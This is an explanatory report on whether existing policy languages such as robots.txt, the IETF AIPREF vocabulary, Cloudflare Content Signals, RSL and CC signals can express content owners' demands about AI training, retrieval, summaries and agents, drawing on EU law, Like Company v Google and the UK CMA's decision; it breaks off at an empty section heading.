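# Can existing policy languages express what content owners want from AI training and AI agents?

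## Background: from web page to trained model, and what a policy language does

A policy language is a syntax and vocabulary for writing rules about how something may be used, in a form that software can read. The most familiar one on the web is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) should not fetch. It dates from 1994, when the main crawlers belonged to search engines. AI companies now collect the same pages to train models and to answer users' questions. Content owners, the people and organisations that hold rights in a work or control its publication, want to tell these companies which uses they allow, which they forbid and which they will sell. Several groups have written new languages or extended old ones for this purpose.

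A rule in such a language has to take effect somewhere between a page's publication and its use by an AI system. This process has several stages, and a rule that works at one can be useless at the next.

### The path of a news article

On 21 July 2023, the Hungarian site balatonkornyeke.hu published an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The article was free to read, and the site's owner, Like Company, earns its money from advertisements. The company later sued Google over the use of its articles and cited this one as its example in court, as Rijo recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026).

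The path begins with a crawl, in which a program requests the page, usually under a name the site can recognise. GPTBot belongs to OpenAI, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, an archive that *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes as the main source of web data for training AI models. The site still has some control at this point because its server can refuse the request. Once an AI company's systems take in a copy, a step called ingestion, the content owner no longer sees what happens to it. The copy is stored, often as part of a large dataset, and may be passed on, so an article that CCBot fetched can reach a developer whose own crawler never visited the site.

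Training uses the stored text to change the model's learned parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model contains no file that corresponds to the dolphin article, though it may be able to reproduce parts of what it was trained on. Deleting the stored copy does not change the parameters. A search engine instead adds the page to an index, which it uses to find and rank results. A reader who clicks on a result lands on the publisher's site and sees the advertisements.

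Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a chatbot a question. The system fetches relevant pages, live or from an index, and gives their text to the model as input for the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and it lets a model trained last year discuss this morning's news. The model then writes its answer, often a summary of the retrieved text. In the Hungarian case, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the dolphin article. The answer described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared that the animals would not adapt, neither of which was in the article. A publisher may therefore want rules on a summary's length, its closeness to the original wording or its credit line, but rules about crawling do not cover these.

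Finally, an agent may visit the site. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps on websites or other services for a user. It might open the article in the user's browser, log in with the user's subscription, or post a comment. An agent can look much like a human reader to the server, so a rule that names crawlers may not cover it.

One fetched copy can also serve several purposes, so a rule at the crawling stage cannot easily separate them. Keller's *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, publishers could refuse a dominant search provider's AI-generated summaries only by leaving its search index.

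### What rules are made of

Policy languages build their rules from a few parts. A permission, such as "search engines may index this article," allows a use. A prohibition, such as "nobody may train a model on this article," forbids one. An obligation is something the user of the content must do, such as "link to the article in every answer that draws on it." The rights language ODRL calls this a duty. A constraint limits a rule, for example by date ("until 31 December 2027"), place or purpose.

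A single offer can combine a permission, a constraint and an obligation, as when a publisher permits retrieval for thirty days at one cent per answer. A crawler can look up a prohibition before it fetches a page, and it can check a date against a clock, but it cannot verify in advance that its operator will pay at the end of the month or delete the copy after thirty days. Purpose is also hard to check, because only the company that takes the content knows how it intends to use it, and the company may change its plans after ingestion.

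### Preference, reservation, licence and access control

A preference is a statement of what the declaring party wants, and it has no legal effect of its own. The declaring party is whoever makes the statement, whether or not they have the right to make it. A reservation is a statement that withdraws a work from the European Union's general exception for text and data mining, and its effect comes from statute. The same text can be either. A line in robots.txt that asks AI companies not to train on a site may be a reservation in the European Union and only a preference elsewhere. Keller notes that whether an expressed preference has legal effect depends on the legal context. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the long-term development of internet standards, similarly wrote in the report of its September 2024 workshop on AI crawling that preferences are "sometimes backed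 by law".

A licence gives permission to use a work, usually on conditions such as payment or credit. Keller sharply distinguishes licensing schemes from preferences and reservations, which concern uses that the law would otherwise allow or forbid. Licensing schemes make access to public pages a transaction, which Keller thinks favours parties that can manage payments and contracts.

An access control, such as a paywall, a login or a network filter, stops the requests it recognises without stating a preference, and it works whether or not the requester has read any policy. Vendors sell access controls together with tools for stating preferences, so a customer may reasonably regard them as one product. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, offers a vocabulary for preferences called Content Signals and a network block for AI crawlers, and by the end of 2025 it was privately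 testing a system that charges crawlers for each request. If a crawler ignores the preference, the text file that states it has no effect, but the network block may still refuse the connection.

### Three tests for a language

Content owners need three things from a policy language, and these are easily confused. A demand is *expressible* if the owner can write it in the language. It is *decidable* if every conforming reader reaches the same decision from what the owner wrote. It is *verifiable* if someone outside the AI company can check that the company complied with it.

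Ordinary prose can express the demand "do not train AI models on our articles," and a publisher can put that sentence in its terms of use, but courts have disagreed about whether it binds a crawler. A German court read EU law to cover a reservation in natural language, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025). In October 2024, in a dispute between the publisher DPG Media and a news aggregator, the Amsterdam District Court instead required metadata, tags or other technical means, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. In early 2025, two crawler operators could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same sentence, each supported by a court's reasoning. Few sites depend on such sentences alone. Lawenda, who crawled 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026, estimates that opt-outs in terms pages concern at most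 0.092 per cent of reachable sites in any of those countries.

The publisher can instead add a line from Cloudflare's vocabulary to robots.txt, `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`, which software can parse without interpreting a paragraph of legal text. But a fixed syntax does not guarantee that every crawler will make the same decision. People disagree about what counts as training, and the IAB's workshop report found considerable differences in how AI crawlers treated robots.txt.

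Even if every crawler read the line in the same way, the publisher would have little means of finding out whether a company obeyed it. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers must list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains in that summary, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*; smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A regional news site can easily fall below the cutoff, and even a listed site can't tell from the summary whether a particular article was used. Like Company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, but the Court's adviser found nothing to support the allegation.

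### The law behind the signals

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines this mining broadly, as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if rightholders have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content on the public web. A developer with lawful access to a work therefore needs authorisation to mine it only if the rightholder has made a valid reservation.

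Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, enforces this requirement.

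The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can comply with Article 53. Under Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, signatories commit to use crawlers that read and follow the current robots.txt standard and any later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, shows to be workable. They also commit to honour other machine-readable protocols if an international or European standards organisation has adopted them, or if an EU-level process has identified them as state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightholders. Article 53 still applies to companies that have not signed the Code.

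An IETF working group was drafting a vocabulary for AI preferences, and the Code's mention of future robots.txt versions made some participants fear that the EU would use a global technical standard to export its own regulation. Keller, who co-edits the draft, argues that the Code's wording does not support this fear, because a vocabulary is not a new version of robots.txt, but reports that the suspicion still complicated the group's work.

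Outside the EU, the same file may have no statutory effect. American copyright law has no general provision on opt-outs from training, and courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis and voids contract terms that exclude it. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, places the EU's opt-out between a duty to license every item and a regime with no restriction on mining. It notes that even under the most liberal regimes, copyright still applies to what a trained system generates. Biga does not oppose easy access to data, but concludes that an opt-out can work only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable ones.

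### The Commission's missing list

The Commission planned to supply such criteria in a list of generally agreed protocols. The CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that a consultation opened on 1 December 2025 and, after an extension, closed on 23 January 2026. The Commission asked how feasible and widely adopted the solutions from a study by the EU's intellectual property office were. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that workshops would follow, after which the Commission would publish the list and review it at least every two years.

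The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies that took part, noted in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) that the Commission had issued a summary report. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology trade association's blog, reports that the participants did not agree and that the Commission delayed the second workshop. It also complains that the Commission shut such associations out and declares all seven candidate protocols unfit. The post is lobbying, so its verdict on the protocols deserves less weight. But Creative Commons, which starts from a very different position, described the situation similarly in *Key Issues* (2026) on 19 October 2026: "No agreed standard." No list had appeared by then.

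The duty to respect reservations still applies, but the gap leaves a publisher that relies on a less common protocol, such as TDMRep, unsure whether an AI company will accept it as a valid reservation. The Commission has been finalising a study of a central registry of reservations, which would identify works by digital fingerprints computed from their content. A reservation in the registry could then apply to any copy a crawler found, including copies on sites the content owner does not control.

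### Like Company v Google

The dolphin case could settle part of this. The Budapest Regional Court referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 3 April 2025 as case C-250/25, the first on generative AI to reach that court. The judges heard the parties on 10 March 2026, and on 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered a non-binding opinion. The judges have begun deliberating but had not ruled by mid-November, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, found no date for a judgment.

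*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers each stage of use separately. Szpunar regards the questions about training as hypothetical and thinks the Court should decline to answer them, but he provisionally answers that the exception for text and data mining generally covers training unless the rightholder has opted out. By Cornelißen's account, he accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt and through Google-Extended, the name that site operators use in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI uses. Terms of use might also suffice, provided that current crawlers can interpret them reliably. The validity of an opt-out written in plain Hungarian would then depend on how well current crawlers can interpret it, and would change as they improve.

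Szpunar treats retrieval differently, as an online use of press publications, and rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly consent to it by leaving articles open to all. Anyone may still repeat the facts. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), infringement of the reproduction right would depend on whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider would be liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them. The dolphin summary, with its invented pool, probably does not meet the test for infringement.

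In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that the reasoning rests on 34 premises about the market, 18 of them unsourced. Schrepel adds that no competition authority has found that publishers are able to bargain, which is the central premise. The objection matters for any policy language that offers licences, because a machine-readable price is of little use to a publisher that is in no position to refuse the buyer.

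If the Court follows its adviser, a publisher's written reservation will give it meaningful legal protection against training, but protection against retrieval will depend much more on access controls and on the wording of each answer. The robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said they intend to honour covers only training, as Cornelißen points out, so it would not have kept the dolphin article out of Gemini's answers.

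## Ten demands that content owners make

Content owners usually state what they want in terms of service, replies to regulators and evidence to parliaments, where they can spell out conditions. They rarely use a policy language. Much of the recent material comes from one consultation by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. In January 2026 the CMA proposed to make Google give publishers more control over how its AI products use pages collected for search. Publishers' associations replied with long lists of requests.

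Ten demands drawn from documents of these kinds make a reasonable test for any policy language, because each calls for a different feature.

| No. | Demand | Feature a language needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No training of generative models | A use category for training, with a clear position on fine-tuning |
| 2 | List and link in search, but no generated summaries | Separate categories for search and for generated answers, even when one crawler fetches the page for both |
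| 3 | Use in answers only with visible credit and a link | An obligation attached to a permission and triggered by each answer |
| 4 | Research training free, commercial training by licence | A constraint on the purpose and on the type of user |
| 5 | Payment per crawl or per answer | A price, a unit to count and a payee |
| 6 | Retrieval allowed, but no stored copies once the licence ends | An obligation that starts when a permission stops |
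| 7 | No passing on, including through a second model trained on the first one's output | Rules that bind later recipients, and a definition of derived material |
| 8 | A user's agent may read a page, but not log in, buy or copy in bulk | Names for actions other than fetching, and a limit on quantity |
| 9 | The terms follow the work to copies on other sites | A way to identify the work itself, whatever its address |
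| 10 | The AI company reports its uses, and the owner can withdraw permission later | A duty to report, and rules that can change after ingestion |

### Training, search and summaries

The New York Times has expanded the list of AI uses it forbids. In August 2023 it forbade using its content to develop software, including training an AI system, as TheWrap reported in *New York Times Moves to Block AI Training From Published Content*. By July 2026, its *Terms of Service* also named fine-tuning, grounding and retrieval-augmented generation. The older wording arguably did not cover a chatbot that looks up an article to answer a question, because looking up an article does not develop software. A policy language has the same problem with uses that its vocabulary does not yet name.

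Scientific publishers try to close that gap with a catch-all phrase. In its *Guidelines on using STM content for Text and Data Mining* (2025), their trade association, STM, advises members to print a reservation of rights beside every article, covering text and data mining, AI training and "similar technologies". Lawyers can dispute what that last phrase includes, and a crawler has no way to apply it.

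Even the scope of "training" is disputed. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of texts. The CMA at first did not plan a separate control for this. Google had told it that fine-tuning was internal processing that did publishers no realistic harm, and that an opt-out would either push their pages down the search results or force Google to maintain duplicate models. The News Media Association, which represents UK news publishers, replied that ranking systems and text generators are distinct, and that models fine-tuned often enough on good journalism would have less need to look it up. If so, refusing only grounding would give a publisher little protection. The CMA's final decision of 3 June 2026, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), included fine-tuning under training in the controls that Google must offer.

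The same decision bears on the second demand. News publishers generally want Google to list their articles and send them readers, but they object to the generated summary that answers the question on the results page. The CMA had observed that clicks to their sites fall materially when a summary appears. The RSL Collective, a non-profit that maintains a format for machine-readable licences called Really Simple Licensing, described the problem to a House of Lords committee in January 2026. In *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, it argued that robots.txt forces a choice between allowing access for indexing and blocking access entirely. This is true where one crawler serves both search and summaries, but not in general, because robots.txt can give different crawlers different instructions.

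Google must now let publishers withhold their content from its AI-generated search features, by directory or by page, and must not demote them in the ordinary results for doing so. Many publishers had asked for more granular controls, such as separate ones for AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). Publishers argued that they might feel obliged to appear in AI Overviews because of its prominence, but want to refuse AI Mode. The CMA saw no convincing case for these more granular controls for now.

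### Credit, research and payment

Owners who accept AI answers want something in return, and credit is the least demanding request. The News Media Association asked for a visible in-line link wherever a sentence or a substantial part of an answer draws on a publisher's content. It also wanted data comparing how often Google cites a publisher with how often it relies on one. The CMA set a looser standard, requiring clear and accurate attribution with a clear way to reach the source. A policy language would have to define which of these standards "credit" means. Otherwise, one company could put a link in the sentence, another could put a footnote behind a button, and both could claim to have given credit.

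Credit for training is harder. In 2025, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, proposed a set of machine-readable conditions called CC signals. Under the credit condition, it expected developers at least to cite the dataset they had trained a model on, and to include a link in the answer when a system retrieves text. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons rejects the claim that language models cannot attribute what they learned in training, and blames the lack of attribution on design choices. For existing systems, though, it demands attribution only where this is technically possible, and its main example is retrieval. The third demand therefore covers only credit in answers.

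STM's guidelines contain the clearest version of the fourth demand. They recommend a policy file with two permissions for mining, distinguished by purpose. Mining is free for purposes that fall under Article 3 of the EU's Copyright Directive, and the miner must first obtain consent for any other purpose. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and publishers cannot opt out. STM's free permission therefore allows only what EU law already allows, though it could be a concession outside the EU.

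The RSL Collective divides users more finely, into commercial, non-commercial, educational, governmental and personal. Neither scheme explains how a server would identify the type of user. A university that trains a model with a company's money could plausibly call itself educational or commercial, and the publisher would see the same request either way.

The fifth demand, which the RSL Collective makes in its evidence, is for a practical way to offer licences and collect payment, because opt-outs alone cannot sustain the production of content. iRights.info's *Really Simple Licensing* (2026) describes the two main ways to charge, which are a fee each time a crawler collects the content and a fee each time an AI system uses it in a result. A site can count crawls in its own server logs, but only the AI company can count uses in results. iRights.info also noted in April 2026 that the AI industry,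 which would have to pay, had said little about the scheme.

Creative Commons proposed a less demanding form of payment called "direct contribution". The developer gives money or a gift in kind and values it in good faith, taking into account its use of the material and its own means. This suits a small archive that does not want to handle sales, but two honest developers could arrive at very different amounts. The condition is easy to write down, but no program could decide whether a given payment met it.

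### Control over copies

A licence to retrieve articles usually involves some storage, and owners want that storage to be temporary. IEEE, the professional society of electrical and electronics engineers, lets software query its digital library on terms that fit the sixth demand fairly well. A developer may present the content only in response to an individual query, and may not keep any of it after the licence ends unless IEEE agrees. IEEE doesn't set a number of days, but if a licence runs for thirty days, deletion is due on the thirtieth. A language that can express deletion at the end of a licence can therefore also express deletion after a set number of days. This obligation is awkward to express because it takes effect when the permission it belongs to lapses.

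News publishers are blunter about their content being passed to others. The New York Times forbids anyone to provide archived or cached datasets of its content to another person or entity. The News Media Association wants Google to get publishers' active permission before it sells, discloses or sublicenses their content to others, because a publisher that agreed to Google's own use did not agree to supply Google's customers. News Media Europe (2026), its continental counterpart, asked the CMA for the same.

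None of these publishers mentions a less obvious route, in which a developer trains one model on text generated by another. That part of the seventh demand comes from researchers. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that second- and third-generation models trained on such synthetic data make the original rights holders untraceable. It belongs in the demand because a developer could otherwise comply with a ban on passing on files by keeping every article on its own servers, and still sell text generated by a model that had learned from them.

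Content owners also make demands about copies that no licensee made. The CMA's draft guidance suggested that Google might reasonably obtain opted-out content through open-source datasets whose makers had acquired it legally. The News Media Association called this a serious risk and asked that Google delete opted-out articles from any such dataset before using it, including copies that came from pirate sites. In late April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade body, wrote to the web archive Common Crawl on behalf of 20 American publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, and urged it to honour their removal requests, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

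A robots.txt file cannot meet this ninth demand, since it applies only to addresses on one site. STM recommends two other methods. A publisher can embed the reservation as a tag in the PDF or e-book file, so that each download includes it. It can also register the work under an International Standard Content Code. This code is a fingerprint, like those in the registry the Commission has been studying, and it still works if someone has stripped the embedded tag. STM gives the tag high priority and asks publishers only to evaluate the code.

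The tenth demand is for reporting and auditing. The News Media Association wants figures on how often Google's AI features show and cite a publisher's content, which kinds of question lead them to do so, and whether advertisements appear beside the answer. It also asked for an independent audit every six months, by experts whom the CMA appoints and Google pays. The CMA instead chose user engagement metrics and periodic compliance reports from Google, though it kept its formal powers to gather evidence. The RSL Collective uses the term "audit trail" for a record that AI systems keep of permissions and licences. Such a record would help an honest company prove that it had permission, but an owner could not use it to discover a use that the company had left out.

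Withdrawal is harder to define. The publishers who wrote to Common Crawl want it to remove pages it has already collected. Hutiri and colleagues want owners to be able to revoke consent or grant it for a limited period. In either case, a policy language would have to specify what the withdrawal covers, because stopping the next crawl, deleting a stored copy and undoing a model's training are very different requests.

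### Agents

eBay controls the publication of its sellers' listings, which makes it a content owner in the broad sense, and it has written some of the most explicit rules on agents. Its user agreement had long barred robots and scrapers. From 20 February 2026, as Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* reported, the ban also named buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". Two months earlier, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay had put similar wording into a policy for robots and agents on its main site, and added instructions for the separate address that hosts its shopping carts. The second step is a workaround. With no word for "buy", a site can only forbid agents to visit the place where buying happens.

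The rule against agents logging in comes from a subscription database's new terms, which The Legal Genealogist examined. The company limits its licence to "personal, non-commercial, and human use" and treats unauthorised access through AI tools as a material breach. The Legal Genealogist concludes that users may not give their passwords to an agent. The rule against bulk copying comes from IEEE.

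None of these three owners expressly allows an agent to read a page, and eBay bans all automated access without its permission. But some publishers already assume that agents read their content. The News Media Association asked Google to report separately whether its members' content had reached a human user or an agent, because advertisers may value the two differently. A newspaper that wanted agents to read its pages would have little use for a language that could only ban them outright.

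### Different owners, different priorities

News publishers care most about the second and third demands because their articles lose value quickly and their income depends on visits. They want page-by-page control so that they can withhold an exclusive investigation and leave the weather report open. Scientific publishers worry more about files, which readers download and libraries keep for decades. They also publish both open-access and subscription articles, so STM notes that a site can reserve mining rights in general but tag an individual open-access PDF to show that they are not reserved, in which case the more specific statement prevails.

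Picture agencies have a different problem because their images often appear on their customers' pages. The News Media Association says that publishers' contracts with freelancers and agencies frequently restrict reuse beyond normal online publication, so a newspaper that allowed AI use of a whole page could breach the contract for the photograph on it. The agency cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file, so it depends on the ninth demand. CEPIC, the agencies' association, notes in *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* (2026) that it replied to the Commission's consultation.

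Many individual artists fear above all the unauthorised use of their style and likeness, including their voices, according to Hutiri and colleagues. None of the ten demands covers this. Copyright generally does not protect a style, and a style has no web address or file to which a rule could attach. Other artists welcome AI use on their own terms. The musician Grimes took part in a pilot scheme that lets people use her voice with their own original songs, but not with other people's songs.

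Supporters of open licences disagree among themselves. Creative Commons designed its licences to work within copyright, and their conditions often do not apply to AI training. It could not just add an AI clause, because its rules forbid anyone to call a work CC-licensed after restricting what the licence permits. It meant CC signals to be a separate layer. Every signal in the 2025 proposal required credit, and an owner could add a requirement for a direct contribution, a contribution to the wider community, or an open AI system. An owner who chose the last of these would be asking developers to use the work and share what they build, which is close to the opposite of opting out.

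Critics objected that nothing compelled a developer to comply. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions about CC Signals* (2026) pointed out that the signals are requests, although the proposal referred to criteria that developers "must meet". Creative Commons largely conceded the point. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reported that its own community had said preferences without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power. The update also said the community may be irreconcilably split, with some members regarding any tool that controls AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal and others regarding such a tool as imperative.

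The revised plan requires attribution. It also includes a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and other stewards set conditions for access to whole collections, with stricter conditions for bulk users and none for uses in the public interest. An alpha version should appear in early 2027, according to Creative Commons' *cc signals*. RSL now includes part of the original idea, letting an owner ask for a contribution in money or in kind instead of a fee.

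### The case for nuanced opt-in

Hutiri and colleagues make the fullest argument for replacing opt-outs with consent. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns one of the largest music catalogues in the world. They argue that an opt-out system opts every work in by default until its owner acts. The owner has to act everywhere, because copies of a popular work are on many sites and new AI systems keep appearing, and developers still decide whether to comply. The paper cites research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset for training models on images and text.

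Their second complaint, which would apply even if every developer behaved well, is that they must decide about training once, for all the model's future uses. They can't allow its use for schoolwork but refuse advertising, or allow use for a year and then reconsider. A valuable song also may not command a high price as training data, because its value to listeners does not correlate directly with what a model gains from it. Owners of the best material therefore risk losing a lot for little gain by agreeing to training.

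The proposed remedy moves the main decision to inference, when a user asks a trained model for something. Suppose a user requests the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. One AI agent identifies the song and the singer, and a second looks them up in a consent registry, where owners record what they allow, for how long and in which combinations. The request fails because Grimes permits her voice only with original material. The song also has no entry, which the system treats as a refusal. The user could try again with a song of their own. If a request succeeds, the system logs it and the owner becomes eligible for payment.

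This is far more expressive than a yes or no, and it would satisfy much of the fifth and tenth demands. But it has a large gap, because the registry checks only references to particular people and works. It would miss a request for "breathy electronic vocals" even if the model learned that sound from one singer. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can give consent for a whole genre. They also leave open who would run the registry, how to settle conflicts between the several owners of one song, and whether software can verify consent accurately. Famous artists would probably benefit most, since users ask for them by name. Finer conditions offer little to artists who want no AI use at all.

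### Research access and the cost of asking

Creative Commons also dislikes binary choices, arguing in *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) that they rarely fit the complexity of the real world. But it worries about how tighter control by owners affects everyone else. Its examples include open-access publishers that recommend more restrictive licences, news sites whose bot-blocking hampers web archives, and the social network X, which shut out researchers by putting its data interface behind a paywall. In each case the owner may have been aiming at large AI companies, but the restriction applies to all machine use.

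Payment could add to the damage. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) accepts that charging crawlers may help websites to keep publishing, but warns that indiscriminate charging could block researchers, educators, non-profits and heritage institutions. A badly designed payment system could obstruct legal rights of access that some of them have, such as the EU's research exception or fair use in the United States. The education writer Stephen Downes found this cautious support for charging incoherent. He considers such systems plainly bad and thinks the safeguards that Creative Commons proposed have no chance of protecting an open web.

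The other objection concerns transaction costs, the time and money spent reaching an agreement. A large model draws on the work of millions of owners, and no developer can negotiate with each of them. The RSL Collective answers that standard, machine-readable terms would let software handle the licensing. That would remove much of the cost of negotiation, but developers would still have to pay the owners. The largest companies can do this most easily. Creative Commons noted in 2025 that small firms, non-profits and academic researchers lack the resources for costly licensing deals.

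Automation also does nothing about owners who never publish any terms. Here the two positions truly conflict, and no policy language can reconcile them because there is no statement for a developer to read. If the owner is silent, Article 4 of the Copyright Directive leaves a lawfully accessible work open to mining, while the consent registry closes it. A photograph whose owner nobody can trace would be available to every developer with lawful access under Article 4, but under the registry only to those protected by an exception such as Article 3.

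## Use categories: what counts as training, search, retrieval and summary

The effect of an owner's published rule depends on the name it gives to the use. Suppose a newspaper forbids "AI training", and a search engine uses its articles to train a small model that only ranks results. Whether the search engine has broken the rule depends on whether a ranking model counts as AI. Adding a price or an expiry date to the rule would not resolve this, because those terms apply only to the uses that the name covers.

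Companies that run crawlers have the same difficulty. In a position paper for the IAB's 2024 workshop, IBM listed the lack of a standard taxonomy of AI uses among the problems it had when collecting public web data.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has been trying to supply such a taxonomy since January 2025. Draft 08 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), published on 14 September 2026, defines three use categories, `train-ai`, `ai-use` and `search`, and an owner marks each with `y` or `n`. A publisher that wants only search listings would write `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. Any category the publisher leaves out has the value "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a company should do in that case. A companion draft covers how sites attach such a line to their pages.

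Software reading an AIPREF statement must ignore labels it does not know, so a publisher cannot gain precision by inventing `summaries=n`; a new category needs a new IETF standards document. Only `y` and `n` count as values, so `train-ai=no` also produces "unknown", and one capital letter in a label voids the whole line. Cloudflare's Content Signals use `ai-train=no` to refuse AI training, so a site that copied that signal into an AIPREF statement would express no preference. All conforming software would reach that result, which makes it decidable, but it isn't what the owner meant.

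### Nested categories and a failed last call

The vocabulary began as a proposal by Open Future, the think tank where Keller works. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reproduces the July 2025 version, which used nested categories. The outermost, Automated Processing, closely followed the EU directive's definition of text and data mining. It contained AI Training (which in turn contained Generative AI Training), AI Use and Search. A preference about an outer category applied to everything inside it unless the owner made an exception. A publisher that refused Automated Processing but allowed Search would therefore refuse every other use, including uses not yet invented.

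Supporters of a catch-all category wanted it to be this broad. At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), Suresh Krishnan, one of the group's chairs, said that a catch-all let owners refuse everything and then allow only the uses they understood and endorsed. Keller argued that EU copyright holders needed a category roughly equivalent to text and data mining in EU law.

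The same breadth worried critics, because automated processing also includes captioning a video and filtering harmful uploads. In the mailing-list thread *AI Processing*, Rescorla (2025) asked how refusing all processing differed from a robots.txt line that tells crawlers to stay away. One difference is that a rule about use can still apply to a copy that someone has already fetched. But access and use are hard to separate. A crawler has to parse a page to find its links, and one participant in the thread read the companion draft as treating parsing as use. On that reading, a crawler that obeyed a refusal of all processing could fetch a page but not follow its links.

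AI Use, the first category to be removed, covered any work that served as input to a trained model in operation. Opponents feared that, as AI spread into ordinary software, the category would give site owners a say over almost any interaction with a page. On 8 August 2025 the chairs saw no path to consensus and told the editors to remove it. Open Future thought this made sense because the category was so hard to define. But rightholders believed they still had some leverage over the use of their work in answers, whereas many thought the damage from training was already done. Open Future expected that, without the category, owners would refuse all automated processing and allow only search, which would defeat the aim of targeted preferences.

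Draft 03, which Keller and Thomson (2025) published on 5 September, kept the other four categories. The chairs then opened a last call, the final round of objections before a working group submits a document for approval. *WG Last Call* (2025) listed issues including the definition of AI, the difference between "unknown" and "allowed", and the breadth of both the catch-all and the training categories. The last call had failed by the end of the month, according to the chairs' slides, IETF's *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025). It seemed to the chairs that only the training preference was within reach of agreement.

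### What search engines told the group

The Zürich meeting changed the approach. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) recounts that participants from AI developers that also run search engines had proposed defining uses by what the user sees. During the discussion, representatives of one search provider confirmed that even a traditional page of links depends heavily on models trained on the indexed content. So a publisher that allowed search but refused training would have let the engine show its pages but not use them to train the models it needs to rank them well.

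The group responded by making the permission for search include the training that search needs. Its new scheme had three categories: producing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks), AI Output, and Search, which required a link and allowed only verbatim excerpts. Participants disagreed so much about the word "search" that they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

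This scheme did not last either. In slides for the November meeting, published by the IETF, the editors asked whether "output" meant only what a human sees, how a system could keep a refused article from affecting its output, and what test would show compliance. The group could not agree on the catch-all and expected the editors to remove both it and AI Output, according to the IETF's machine-generated *Session Summary* (2025). By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to the IETF minutes (2026).

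Draft 07, which Keller and Thomson published on 19 August 2026, was that minimum. It kept only `train-ai` and `search`. Its search category excluded generated summaries, and no other category covered them. A publisher could allow search without allowing summaries, but it could not refuse summaries, and a company that checked for the publisher's preference on them would have found none. The second of the ten demands was to be listed in search but not summarised, and the draft could express only the first half.

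Draft 08 brought back `ai-use` less than four weeks later. The category now covers the use of a work as input to a generative model, unless the user provided the work directly. The 2025 version covered every trained model and had no exemption for users. With the new category, a publisher can state the second demand in full as `ai-use=n, search=y`. But the draft carries a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus, and the group has missed its August 2026 milestone. In early November, the group was still collecting proposals on open issues for a meeting in San Francisco and polling members about another in February 2027.

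### The dispute over retrieval

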